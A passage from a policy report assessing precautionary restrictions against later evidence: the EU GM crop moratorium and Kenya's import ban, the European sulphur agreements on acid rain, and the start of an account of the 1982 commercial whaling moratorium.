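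Britain tested the same concern during the moratorium. In the Farm Scale Evaluations, researchers split each of about 60 to 70 fields per crop in half and sowed one half with a herbicide-tolerant variety. They reported in 2003 that the GM halves of the beet and spring oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies. The GM maize halves had more weeds, partly because the conventional maize received atrazine, a powerful herbicide that the EU later banned. The harm depended on which herbicide farmers used and how thoroughly it worked, so a rule about spraying would have addressed it more directly than a rule about genetic modification.

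### Yields and pesticides

The cost of keeping GM crops out depends on how much they help farmers. The most cited estimate comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), in which Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim averaged the percentage differences between GM and conventional soybean, maize and cotton across 147 studies, including farm surveys and field trials from around the world.

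| Outcome | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | +2%, not significant |
| Farmers' profit | +68% | +69% | +64% |

The profit figure can be so much higher than the yield figure because profit is a small share of a farmer's revenue. A farmer who sells crops worth $1,000 and spends $700 earns $300. If yield rises by 22% and costs by 3%, as in the meta-analysis, profit rises to $1,220 − $721 = $499, an increase of 66%.

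Critics object mainly to the comparisons behind these averages. Farmers choose whether to buy GM seed, and those who buy it first may be richer, better educated or more skilful. If these farmers would have harvested 10% more anyway, the seed itself raised yields by about 11% (1.22 ÷ 1.10), not 22%. Many of the studies also cover the first years of Bt cotton in India, when the technology worked best. K. R. Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone (2020) found that Indian farmers later spent more on insecticide than they had before Bt cotton was introduced, as some pests became resistant and others multiplied.

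National statistics show less benefit. The National Academies found no sign in American data that GM varieties had made maize, soybean or cotton yields rise faster than before. Jack Heinemann and colleagues (2014) pointed out that maize yields in western Europe, where farmers planted almost no GM seed, had kept pace with those in the Midwest. Farmers in rich countries already controlled most pests with chemicals, so GM varieties could save less of their crop.

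A randomised trial in Bangladesh avoided the problem of farmers choosing their own seed. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues assigned villages by lottery to receive either Bt eggplant or the same variety without the Bt gene. They reported in 2021 that Bt raised yields by about 51% and that farmers growing it sprayed less often. Eggplant suffers unusually heavy insect damage, so the result doesn't carry over to every crop, but it shows that insect resistance can bring large gains. Klümper and Qaim also found larger gains in poor countries, so the benefit to European farmers was probably much smaller than the pair's headline figure of 22%.

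### What the delays cost

The three most widely cited estimates of the cost of delay all depend on a model of a world with faster approval.

| Estimate | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice in India (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) | 1.4 million life-years lost in about a decade | A usable crop was ready by the early 2000s |
| GM crops in the EU (Kovak and colleagues, 2022) | 33 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year | European farmers adopt GM crops at American rates |
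| Insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria (Wesseler and colleagues, 2017) | $33–46 million and 100–3,000 lives for each year of delay | Regulation caused the delay, and farmers adopt the crop gradually |

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of this vitamin blinds up to 500,000 children a year and that half of them die within 12 months, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that for the delay to make sense, the drawbacks of Golden Rice must have seemed equivalent to at least $199 million a year to Indian officials. That sum is an inference about officials' beliefs or the pressures on them, and nobody has measured such a cost.

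The estimate of lives lost is open to challenge because the rice was not ready. The first version, announced in 2000, contained too little beta-carotene to be much use. A version with up to 23 times as much followed in 2005, but when breeders put it into local varieties, the line they had chosen yielded poorly, and they had to switch to another. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2017 that these breeding problems caused more of the delay than activists did. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blames regulation for most of the delay, partly because the rules made developers commit to a single genetic line early on. Both explanations are probably partly right, so regulation caused only part of the estimated loss in India.

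European policy caused an even smaller part. India approved Bt cotton through its own system in 2002, during the European moratorium, and the Cartagena Protocol did not require it to refuse anything.

Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated that if European farmers grew five GM crops as widely as American farmers do, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes, equal to 7.5% of the EU's agricultural emissions. Most of the reduction would occur outside Europe, because larger European harvests would let farmers elsewhere clear less land. The estimate depends on the size of the yield gains, which may be small in Europe, and on whether cheaper crops would lead people to consume more. The moratorium ended in 2004, and the slow approvals and national opt-outs that followed account for more of the present gap between European and American planting than the moratorium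 does.

The African estimates are more strongly linked to Europe, but indirectly. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States argued at the WTO that the moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in GM products and impede research. Some African governments feared losing export sales to Europe, and some modelled their laws on European ones. But South Africa had grown GM crops since the late 1990s, and Nigeria approved its GM cowpea in 2019, so European policy alone did not determine whether African countries grew GM crops. The thirtyfold range in the estimate of lives also shows how little anyone knows about how many deaths a larger harvest would prevent.

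The moratorium delayed some two dozen products by about five years in a rich region with plenty of food, so the direct losses were probably modest. The losses were larger in poor countries, if the field evidence on insect-resistant crops is roughly right, but they also depended on choices by those countries' own governments, courts and campaigners.

### The case for caution

Supporters of the restrictions argue that an absence of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. In *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a 2015 statement signed by several hundred people, Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues stressed the lack of studies that follow people who eat GM food. Such studies would be hard to do in the United States, where for twenty years most GM food carried no label and people could not know how much of it they ate. The argument had force in 1999, but it is weaker now that researchers have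 fed GM maize to rats for most of their lives, in a trial large enough to detect the effect Séralini's group claimed, and found no harm. A small, slow effect in humans remains possible, but that is equally true of new conventional varieties, which reach the market with far less testing.

The moratorium can also be defended as a decision regardless of what was later learned about the crops. In 1999 American farmers had grown GM crops for only three years. Europe had enough food, so it lost little by waiting, and it could learn from millions of hectares across the Atlantic at no risk to itself. Under those conditions, waiting for evidence is usually the better choice. The same reasoning counts against waiting once the evidence is available, and it never applied well to countries where people were going hungry.

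Some opponents worry less about safety than about who owns the seed. After a series of mergers, four companies sell more than half the world's commercial seed, and patents let them charge farmers for new seed each season. Restricting GM crops is a poor remedy, because expensive approvals favour large firms. In a 2011 industry survey, the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market was $136 million, about a quarter of it for regulation. Few universities can afford that. Public institutes did develop Golden Rice, and poor farmers may replant its seed without paying for the patents.

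The right to choose is a better argument, because it does not depend on the food being dangerous. Some people object to GM food on religious or ethical grounds, and organic farmers lose their certification if they use it. Labels and separate supply chains, which the five governments asked for in 1999, protect that choice. A ban also denies the choice to people who want the product. In July 2026 the English High Court found that ministers had acted unlawfully in relaxing the rules for gene-edited crops, according to The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful*. Officials had misinformed the responsible minister about his legal powers. The court also recognised that the absence of compulsory labels makes it harder and more expensive for farmers and shops to avoid these crops.

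### Gene editing in Europe

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes at a chosen place without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that plants changed this way fall under the GM rules. EU lawmakers have now reversed that for many of these plants. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives 17 June 2026 as the date of the final vote, and Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports that the regulation passed by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions. It entered into force on 16 July, and most of it will apply from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

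The law divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) into two categories.

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Limited ones that could also arise naturally or through ordinary breeding | More extensive or complex ones |
| Before sale | Regulators verify the category | GM-style risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | On seed only | Full labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
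| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticidal substance cannot qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change. Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production*. The evidence supports excluding herbicide-tolerant plants, because herbicide tolerance is the trait that has caused problems in the field, but not insect-resistant ones, which have mostly reduced spraying.

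Companies may still patent NGT plants, and Parliament rejected amendments to curb this, so the dispute over ownership continues. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also notes that the law leaves out farm animals and microorganisms. The older GM rules still cover crops with genes from unrelated species, and would apply to Golden Rice, which contains a maize gene and a bacterial gene.

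### Golden Rice in the Philippines

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat, according to PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop it. In October 2022 opponents including Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG asked the courts to stop it. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and halted work on Bt eggplant. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024) reports that the court relied on the constitutional rights to health and a sound environment.

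The judges cited "conflicting scientific views" and barred commercial growing until the agencies prove that the crops are safe. In a second ruling that August, they upheld the order for these two crops, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their impact, as the Inquirer reported. The phrase comes from Principle 15, but the court made such certainty a condition for growing the crops, which no new food could meet.

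Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the ban was still in force in December 2025, while the Supreme Court reviewed it. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (June 2026) mentioned Supreme Court rulings on both crops but gave no dates or details, so it is unclear whether the Court has decided the case.

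Philippine regulators continue to approve other GM crops. Farmers grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 regulators approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. The Cartagena Protocol is the international basis for the country's biosafety rules, according to the same article. Regulators allowed Golden Rice under those rules, but a national court, applying the constitution, stopped it.

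### Two restrictions, scored separately

The Cartagena Protocol restricts nothing by itself, so only the restrictions that governments imposed can receive a verdict.

| Question | EU moratorium, 1998–2004 | Kenya's import ban, 2012–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the hazard real? | Not for food; yes for weeds and wildlife where farmers grow herbicide-tolerant crops | No |
| Was it large? | Moderate, and manageable through rules on spraying | No |
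| Did the restriction fit it? | Poorly; it also stopped Bt crops and imports for food and feed | No; it answered a study that was too small to support it |
| What did it cost? | Probably little in Europe, more where other countries followed its example | Unmeasured, but it kept out cheaper maize during droughts |

The European moratorium was *overbroad*. Herbicide-tolerant crops warranted rules on how farmers spray them, and the Farm Scale Evaluations gave Europe some of the evidence it needed to write those rules. For products intended only for import as food or feed, the moratorium was a *false positive*, since those imports did not threaten Europe's weeds and butterflies.

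Kenya's ban was also a *false positive*, and it lasted almost nine years after the journal retracted the study behind it. The evidence for this verdict comes from long feeding trials and two decades of consumption in North America. The verdict applies to the kinds of GM food that people have eaten so far. A future crop with a new protein would still need its own tests, as the Brazil nut soybean did.

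## Acid rain: the European sulphur agreements

Governments signed the European sulphur agreements mainly to save lakes and forests. Later research confirmed the damage to lakes but found that most forests were not dying as forecasters had warned. It also found that the same pollution shortens people's lives, so reducing it had a large benefit that negotiators had hardly considered.

### From chimney to lake

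Acid rain starts with sulphur dioxide (SO₂), which comes mostly from burning coal and oil, and with nitrogen oxides, which form in any hot flame.

1. Over hours or days, the gases turn into acids. In cloud droplets, hydrogen peroxide converts sulphur dioxide into sulphuric acid: SO₂ + H₂O₂ → H₂SO₄. A reactive fragment of water turns nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid: NO₂ + OH → HNO₃.
2. Wind carries the acids and unconverted gases hundreds of kilometres, and tall chimneys help them travel. They reach the ground in rain, snow and fog, or settle as dry gas and particles.
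3. In the soil, the acid displaces calcium and magnesium, which water then washes away. Weathering rock replaces them, quickly on limestone and very slowly on granite.
4. Where calcium and magnesium run low, the acid dissolves aluminium instead. Aluminium can damage tree roots, and in lakes and streams it damages the gills of fish.

The same rain can therefore kill the fish in a Norwegian lake and do nothing to a lake on chalk.

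In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén blamed foreign sulphur for acidifying Scandinavian waters. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, recall that an OECD committee was sceptical, since most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. They changed their minds when the Swedish delegate pointed out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries then tracked the pollution, and in 1977 they concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. They used models to produce "blame matrices", tables of how much of each country's sulphur landed in each of the others.

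The 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution set up joint research but required no specific cuts. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 required its parties to reduce their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. The figure came from a group of willing countries, not from an estimate of what lakes or forests needed. The list of 21 signatories in Hansard's *HL Deb 19 November 1985 vol 468 c542WA* (1985) includes both German states and the Soviet Union but not Britain, whose power stations sent sulphur to Scandinavia. According to Dimitrov, Poland and Spain stayed out because of the cost, and only Britain and the United States said that the science needed more work.

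Nobody knew exactly how much acidity a given cut in sulphur emissions would remove, or how much of a lake's acidity was natural. In 1984 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said it could forecast the cost of controls reasonably well but could not yet accurately evaluate the damage or the benefits of preventing it. The harm to fish was much better established. A Norwegian research programme from 1972 to 1980 had linked sulphur from distant sources to the loss of salmon and trout, but had found no significant effect on Norway's forests. The protocol was therefore precautionary for forests, but close to ordinary prevention for lakes.

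### The forests that were expected to die

In 1980 the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was releasing aluminium into forest soils and threatening Europe's trees. The press called the threat *Waldsterben*, "forest death". In 1981 Ulrich told a Hamburg newspaper that the first large forests would die within five years and could no longer be saved (Schäffer 2023, *Stirbt der Wald*).

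The Munich botanist Otto Kandler collected several of these specific forecasts, including one for the state of Baden-Württemberg, in *Epidemiological Evaluation of the Development of Waldsterben in Germany*. He later compared them with ten years of data in *The air pollution/forest decline connection*.

| Forecast from the early 1980s | What happened in West Germany |
|---|---|
| The first large forests die within five years | Surveys from 1984 to 1992 showed no rise in tree deaths |
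| Spruces and pines with symptoms die within about three years | Damage to conifers was slightly lower in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s |
| All spruces and firs on Baden-Württemberg's observation plots die by 1990–1992 | Growth and harvests in the state's public forests rose by almost 20% in 20 years |
| Foresters must fell an extra 10 million cubic metres in 1984, a fifth of the usual harvest | They needed no substantial extra felling |

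The Helsinki Protocol cannot explain why the early deadlines passed without mass deaths of trees, because it entered into force only in September 1987, after Ulrich's five years had run out. Earlier government action might have helped the forests survive. West Germany began removing sulphur from power station smoke in 1983, and foresters spread lime to neutralise the soil. But soil that has lost its calcium over decades does not recover in two or three years.

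Kandler also cites evidence that does not depend on estimating what would have happened without controls. Researchers enclosed living spruce branches in chambers for up to four years, some with ordinary mountain air and some with purified air, and found no difference in photosynthesis. Across 7,016 survey sites, thin foliage was associated with old trees, high ground and fast-draining soil, but not with air pollution. Trees on acid soils had lost the least foliage, the opposite of what Ulrich's theory predicted. In one experiment, six years of artificial acid rain left the crowns of old spruces slightly fuller.

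This evidence refutes the forecast of rapid death, but it is less informative about slow damage. Enclosing a branch in a chamber tests the effect of air but not soil, and six years is short for a process that takes decades. Trees can also grow faster even as some nutrients are lost, because nitrogen from the air can fertilise them while acidifying the soil.

Pollution did kill trees in some places. In the Ore Mountains, between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, sulphur dioxide from power stations burning brown coal damaged several thousand square kilometres of forest and killed conifers along the ridge, about 900 metres up. The gas poisoned the trees directly, a kind of damage foresters had known about since the nineteenth century. Newspapers printed photographs of the ridge as typical of *Waldsterben*, so readers saw a local disaster as the future of every German forest.

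The other clear case is in the mountains of the eastern United States, where many red spruces died from the 1960s onwards. Clouds there are more acidic than rain and surround the trees for much of the year. Donald DeHayes and colleagues showed in 1999 that acid mist leaches calcium from spruce needles and makes them less able to survive hard frosts. These forests also lost trees to an introduced insect, which killed most of the mature Fraser firs in the southern Appalachians.

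### Lakes that recover slowly

Different species of diatoms, microscopic algae with glassy shells, live at different levels of acidity, so the shells in each dated layer of lake mud show how acid the water was at the time. *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (Schindler, 1992) describes how American researchers used this method in the Adirondack mountains of New York. About 40% of the lakes there had a natural pH below 6. (A lower pH is more acid, and each whole step is a tenfold change.) Most of those lakes had become more acid during the twentieth century, and the timing matched the pollution rather than changes in land use.

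Schindler, a Canadian ecologist, had deliberately acidified the whole of Lake 223 in Ontario. The lake lost roughly a third of its species as its pH fell from 6.5 to about 5.

European sulphur emissions have fallen by 80% or more from their peak. John Stoddard and colleagues examined about 200 lakes and streams in *Regional trends in aquatic recovery from acidification in North America and Europe* (1999). They found that as sulphate declined, waters were regaining their ability to neutralise acid in Europe, but in only one of five North American regions. They attributed the failure in three of the other regions to soils that had lost calcium and magnesium faster than sulphate fell. Fish and insects take longer to recover because they have to return from other waters, and a burst of acid from melting snow can kill those that return even when the lake is healthy for most of the year. Grennfelt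 and colleagues expect effects of past emissions to last for decades.

Recovery was harder than Schindler expected in 1992, when he thought lakes would improve even faster than the American models predicted. But he was right that emission cuts would help, which a US government summary had denied in 1987.

### The American dispute over a false alarm

That summary came from the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which the US government set up in 1980. The programme cost more than $500 million in ten years and involved over 3,000 scientists. Its 1987 summary described the acid rain problem as small. It counted a lake as damaged only if its pH was below 5, so Lake 223 would have been classed as healthy. Canada's environment minister called the report "voodoo science". The director resigned, and according to Schindler a representative of the programme later retracted the summary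 before Congress.

NAPAP's final findings in 1990 supported two opposite readings. *No Pap* (1990), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that acid rain was not much of a problem, because only 4% of the lakes sampled were acidic and nothing showed harm to crops. Schindler pointed to the technical volumes behind the summary, in which NAPAP accepted that lakes begin to lose species below pH 6 and reported that many trout populations had disappeared from the north-east. NAPAP also attributed between 47% and 75% of the acidic waters in the eastern states to acid deposition, depending on whether one counts lakes or streams.

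Both sides quoted real findings. The 4% figure includes only lakes that had used up their capacity to neutralise acid, and leaves out those that were losing species as that capacity declined. It is also an average over a large area, much of which has soils that protect the water. NAPAP did not count Canadian lakes, although some of the acid reaching them came from the United States. Schindler put the number of acidified lakes in Canada in the hundreds of thousands. The sceptics were right about crops, and right that the most alarming claims about American forests lacked support.

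The programme's 1996 report, delivered to Congress two years late (NAPAP 1998), was less equivocal. It confirmed the harm to high-elevation spruce and fir, and its covering letter said that the benefits of control could far outweigh the costs. Hansen and Tickner, who reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, relied on this report to class acid rain as a real risk.

Congress had already ordered cuts in 1990. Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee judges in *NAPAP: A lesson in science, policy* that the programme had almost no influence on that law, while NAPAP (2011) presents the law as the culmination of its research. If Russell is right, the programme produced good science during the ten-year wait for evidence, but that science did little to improve the decision.

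### The benefit nobody was negotiating for

The preamble to the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985) lists damage to forests, soils, waters and historic monuments and, lastly, harm to human health "under certain circumstances". Doctors knew that breathing concentrated sulphur dioxide was dangerous, but negotiators regarded this as a problem for individual cities. A Swedish study for the UN's 1972 environment conference had estimated deaths from sulphur pollution, but this had little influence on the treaty.

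Some sulphur dioxide turns into fine sulphate particles, less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, which travel as far as acid rain and penetrate deep into the lungs. In the 1990s, American studies that followed hundreds of thousands of adults found higher death rates in cities with more of these particles, even after allowing for smoking and other differences.

Economists convert such results into a monetary benefit. Suppose an extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises death rates by 5%, roughly what these studies suggest. In a region of 10 million people where about 100,000 die each year, cutting particles by 2 micrograms would lower the death rate by 1% and prevent 1,000 deaths a year. At $6 million for each death avoided, a typical American figure, the benefit is $6 billion a year.

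Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills made this calculation for the whole American programme in *A fresh look at the benefits and costs of the US acid rain program* (2005). They estimated benefits of $122 billion a year by 2010 and costs of $3 billion. Reductions in fine particles accounted for more than 90% of the benefits. The benefits they could price from clearer views in national parks and healthier lakes were only about equal to the cost of the controls.

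The calculation treats all fine particles as equally harmful, though sulphate may be less toxic than soot. Even if the health benefit were a tenth as large, it would still be more than three times the cost. In Europe, health became the main reason for further cuts after 2000, and in 2012 governments added fine particles to the convention's rules.

### What the controls cost

The United States did not sign the Helsinki Protocol, but it kept unusually good records of its own sulphur programme. A 1990 law capped power stations' total sulphur emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) compared earlier forecasts with the first results.

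| | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 1995 | $573 million to $1,338 million | $726 million |
| Removing a ton of SO₂ with a scrubber | $455–474 | $282 |
| Price of a permit to emit one ton | $500–600 | $68 to about $90 in 1996 |
| Yearly cost by 2010 | $4 billion (1990 forecast) | under $2 billion (1994 forecast) |

The fall in permit prices exaggerates the savings, because a permit's price reflects the cost of removing one more ton, and companies had already built more scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the smoke, than they needed. The total cost for 1995 is a better guide. NAPAP places it at the bottom of the forecast range, although two of the six forecasts were lower. Costs stayed down partly because scrubbers improved and partly because cheaper rail freight brought low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power stations in the Midwest.

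European countries had neither that coal nor a permit market, so they probably paid more per ton. InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, reports that all 21 parties met the 30% target and that together they cut emissions by more than half. The treaty was only partly responsible. West Germany acted because it feared for its forests, and emissions in eastern Europe fell substantially only when heavy industry collapsed around 1990.

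These accounts leave out a drawback of cutting sulphur emissions. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight and cool the climate, so removing them has exposed some of the warming from greenhouse gases.

### Replacing the flat 30%

A uniform percentage ignores the difference between granite and chalk. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base future sulphur cuts on "critical loads". A critical load is the most pollution an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. For acidity, a simplified version is:

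critical load = acid that weathering and dust can neutralise − capacity lost in harvested timber − capacity the water needs to keep fish alive

An invented example, in kilograms of sulphur per hectare per year, shows what this changes.

| | Granite | Limestone |
|---|---|---|
| Acid that weathering and dust can neutralise | 9 | 60 |
| Capacity lost in timber | 1 | 1 |
| Capacity needed for fish | 2 | 2 |
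| Critical load | 6 | 57 |
| Sulphur arriving | 20 | 20 |
| Left after a 30% cut | 14 | 14 |

After a 30% cut, the granite area still receives more than twice as much sulphur as it can tolerate, while the limestone area never needed a cut. Protecting the granite area requires a 70% cut in the countries its sulphur comes from.

Each country mapped its own critical loads. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, used these maps, the blame matrices and the cost of controls to calculate the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring pollution down towards the critical loads. Reaching the critical load everywhere was too expensive, so negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap. Under the Oslo Protocol of 1994, Germany had to cut emissions by 83% from the 1980 level by 2000, while Greece and Portugal did not have to cut at all by then. Britain,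 which had refused the flat 30% cut, accepted 80% by 2010.

This was a more thorough correction than the London Convention's review of radioactive waste, which reconsidered a ban that nobody wanted to lift. In the sulphur negotiations, both industry and negotiators had asked for a sounder basis. The reliability of the new limits still depended on the underlying biology. The limits for lakes rested on direct evidence about fish, but those for forests used the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water, which assumes the mechanism that Kandler's survey data had failed to support.

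### Scoring the sulphur agreements

Acid deposition was a real hazard for lakes and streams on thin soils and for some mountain forests, but there was no real danger that it would kill forests across Europe.

The damage to fresh water was large in Scandinavia, eastern Canada and parts of the north-eastern United States, but slight in most other places. The harm to health was probably larger than all the ecological damage that economists have been able to price.

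The 30% cut was too weak for the most sensitive lakes and unnecessary for others. The Oslo limits suited the lakes much better. They were not designed to protect health, which benefits most from cuts upwind of large cities, but reducing sulphur was the right remedy for both acidified lakes and harm to health.

The controls cost billions of dollars a year, in the United States less than the government first expected and far below the estimated benefits.

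Later research vindicated the agreements, though partly for reasons other than the original ones. Damage to lakes was enough to justify a treaty, but most of the measured benefit has been to human health. Luck also played a part, because forecasts of dying forests helped persuade West Germany to cut sulphur quickly, and the cuts were worth making even though the forecasts were wrong.

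## Commercial whaling: the moratorium adopted in 1982

Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century and cut many populations by up to 90%, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). In 1982, governments agreed that commercial whaling could devastate whale populations but disagreed about whether the remaining whaling was still doing so. Scientists could not settle this because they did not know how many whales were left.

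The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has set catch limits since the late 1940s under a treaty meant to conserve whales and allow the "orderly development of the whaling industry". Changing the limits requires three-quarters of the votes, and a government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. In July 1982 the Commission adopted a proposal from the Seychelles by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). The proposal set commercial catch limits at zero for all stocks (groups of whales of one species in one area) from the 1985/86 season for whaling on the open sea and the 1986 season for coastal whaling. The Commission promised to review the decision "based upon the best scientific advice" and to consider other limits by 1990. Indigenous hunts, such as those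 in Alaska and Greenland, continued under separate rules.

### What the scientists advised

The Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a general moratorium. After a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium in 1972, the committee agreed by consensus that a blanket ban could not be justified scientifically. Goodman (2017) writes in *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* that the committee did not advise in 1982 that conservation required a moratorium either. Goodman has served on Japan's delegation, but Fisheries and Oceans Canada also recorded in 1980 that the committee had made no clear recommendation for a moratorium. Norway and Japan argued that the ban broke the treaty, which requires changes to the catch rules to be based on scientific findings.

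But the committee could not say which catches were safe either. Gambell (1993), the Commission's secretary, explains why in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*. The rules in force since 1975 based catch limits on the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can replace every year. Whales breed faster when fewer are competing for food, so this yield is highest when a stock has fallen to somewhat more than half its original size. Whalers could take up to 90% of the yield from a stock at or above that level, less from one slightly below it, and nothing from one more than 10% below it.

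An invented example shows why this failed. Suppose 60,000 whales are alive, scientists estimate there were originally 100,000, and the best level is 60% of the original number. The stock is at its best level, so whalers may take the full 90%. The next year scientists raise their estimate of the original number to 112,000. The best level rises to 67,200, the stock is now almost 11% below it, and the limit drops to zero, although the number of living whales has not changed. By the early 1980s the committee could hardly agree on any limits except zero for depleted stocks.

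Estimates of living whales were no better. In 1977 scientists put the number of bowhead whales off Alaska at 600 to 2,000, and the International Whaling Commission banned the indigenous hunt, though it soon allowed a small catch again. The Commission now estimates that there were 16,800 in 2011, after growth of about 3.7% a year since 1978. This implies about 5,000 in 1978, more than double the top of the earlier range. People had assumed there were about 100,000 southern fin whales, but surveys reported in 1989 put the number at only 2,096 to 4,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survival Questioned*. Those surveys covered only waters south of 60°S.

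For decades whaling governments had cited this kind of uncertainty as a reason not to cut catches, but in 1982 the majority of the Commission treated it as a reason to stop. Holdgate (2007), reviewing Michael Heazle's book *Scientific Uncertainty and the Politics of Whaling*, describes this reversal and agrees that it came far too late for the large whales. The argument applied to every stock because the method had failed, not just one estimate. Politics mattered too. The International Whaling Commission had grown from 14 members in 1972 to 39, and its own account, *The 'moratorium'*, lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the reasons for the vote.

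### Species protected before 1982

The moratorium often gets credit for saving whales that the Commission had stopped whalers from hunting, at least legally, years earlier.

| Whales | Earlier protection | What the 1982 decision added |
|---|---|---|
| Right and gray | From the 1930s | Nothing |
| Humpback | Southern Hemisphere 1963, worldwide 1966 | Nothing |
| Blue | Most Antarctic waters 1963, whole Southern Hemisphere by 1967 | Nothing |
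| Fin | Southern Hemisphere 1976 | Mainly the North Atlantic |
| Sperm | Zero limits almost everywhere in 1981 | A lasting halt in the North Pacific, where the Commission had just reopened the hunt |
| Minke and Bryde's | Only some stocks | Most of the remaining catch |

In 1979 the Commission had also banned factory ships, which process whales at sea, from hunting anything but minkes. The 1982 decision therefore mainly protected minkes, the smallest of the great whales, which whalers had largely ignored until the larger species ran out. Commercial catch limits totaled about 14,000 whales for 1982 and 12,000 for 1983.

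Southern humpbacks had been legally protected for 23 years when the moratorium took effect. A population growing at 7% a year, the rate the Commission reports off Brazil, grows almost fivefold in that time. Effective protection probably began later. Soviet fleets illegally killed large numbers of protected right whales up to the 1970s, as the BBC's *Great whales* notes, and they took humpbacks too. If humpbacks were safe only from 1972, when the Commission began placing international observers with whaling fleets, they could still have more than doubled by 1986. Their recovery is good evidence that protecting a depleted species works, but weak evidence for the moratorium. At most, the moratorium helped humpbacks by reducing the number of ships that might have taken them illegally.

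### What later surveys found

To count whales, a ship sails along planned lines while observers record each whale and its distance from the line. Statisticians estimate how many whales the observers missed and apply the result to the whole area. The Commission's agreed estimates, with 95% ranges in brackets, are:

| Population | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, parts of the Antarctic | 10,230 (5,700–18,300), 1985–1991 | 42,000 (33,000–52,000), 1991–2004 |
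| Blue, Southern Hemisphere, without the pygmy subspecies | 450 (200–1,000), 1978–1984 | 2,300 (1,150–4,500), 1991–2004 |
| Fin, East Greenland to the Faroes | 14,800 (11,000–20,000), 1987–1989 | 40,800 (28,000–59,000), 2015 |
| Antarctic minke | 720,000 (510,000–1,010,000), 1985–1991 | 515,000 (360,000–730,000), 1991–2004 |
| Minke, north-east Atlantic | 65,000 (44,000–95,000), 1989 | 104,700 (75,200–145,750), 2014–2019 |

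The humpback figures imply growth of about 15% a year, faster than humpbacks can breed, so part of the apparent increase must come from sampling error or differences between the surveys. Other evidence supports a real but slower recovery.

Antarctic blue whales increased by about 8.2% a year (range 3.8 to 12.5%) between 1978/79 and 2003/04, but were still at about 1% of their original number, which the Antarctic Environments Portal puts at roughly 256,000. The eastern North Pacific population, about 2,000 animals, is close to recovery. Hunting blue whales had also been banned since the 1960s, so their growth is little better than that of humpbacks as evidence of the moratorium's effect.

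The Commission has no agreed estimate for southern fin whales. The North Atlantic stock is a better test because the 1982 decision newly protected it. That stock almost tripled between 1988 and 2015, growing by about 3.8% a year, although one review suggested that the survey method may count too many fin whales. If whalers had taken 200 a year throughout, close to the limit that Iceland's scientists recommended for 2018 to 2025, the population would still have more than doubled. It would have been about 9,000 smaller in 2015, including the loss of calves those whales would have had. The moratorium probably sped up the recovery, but a modest catch would not have prevented it.

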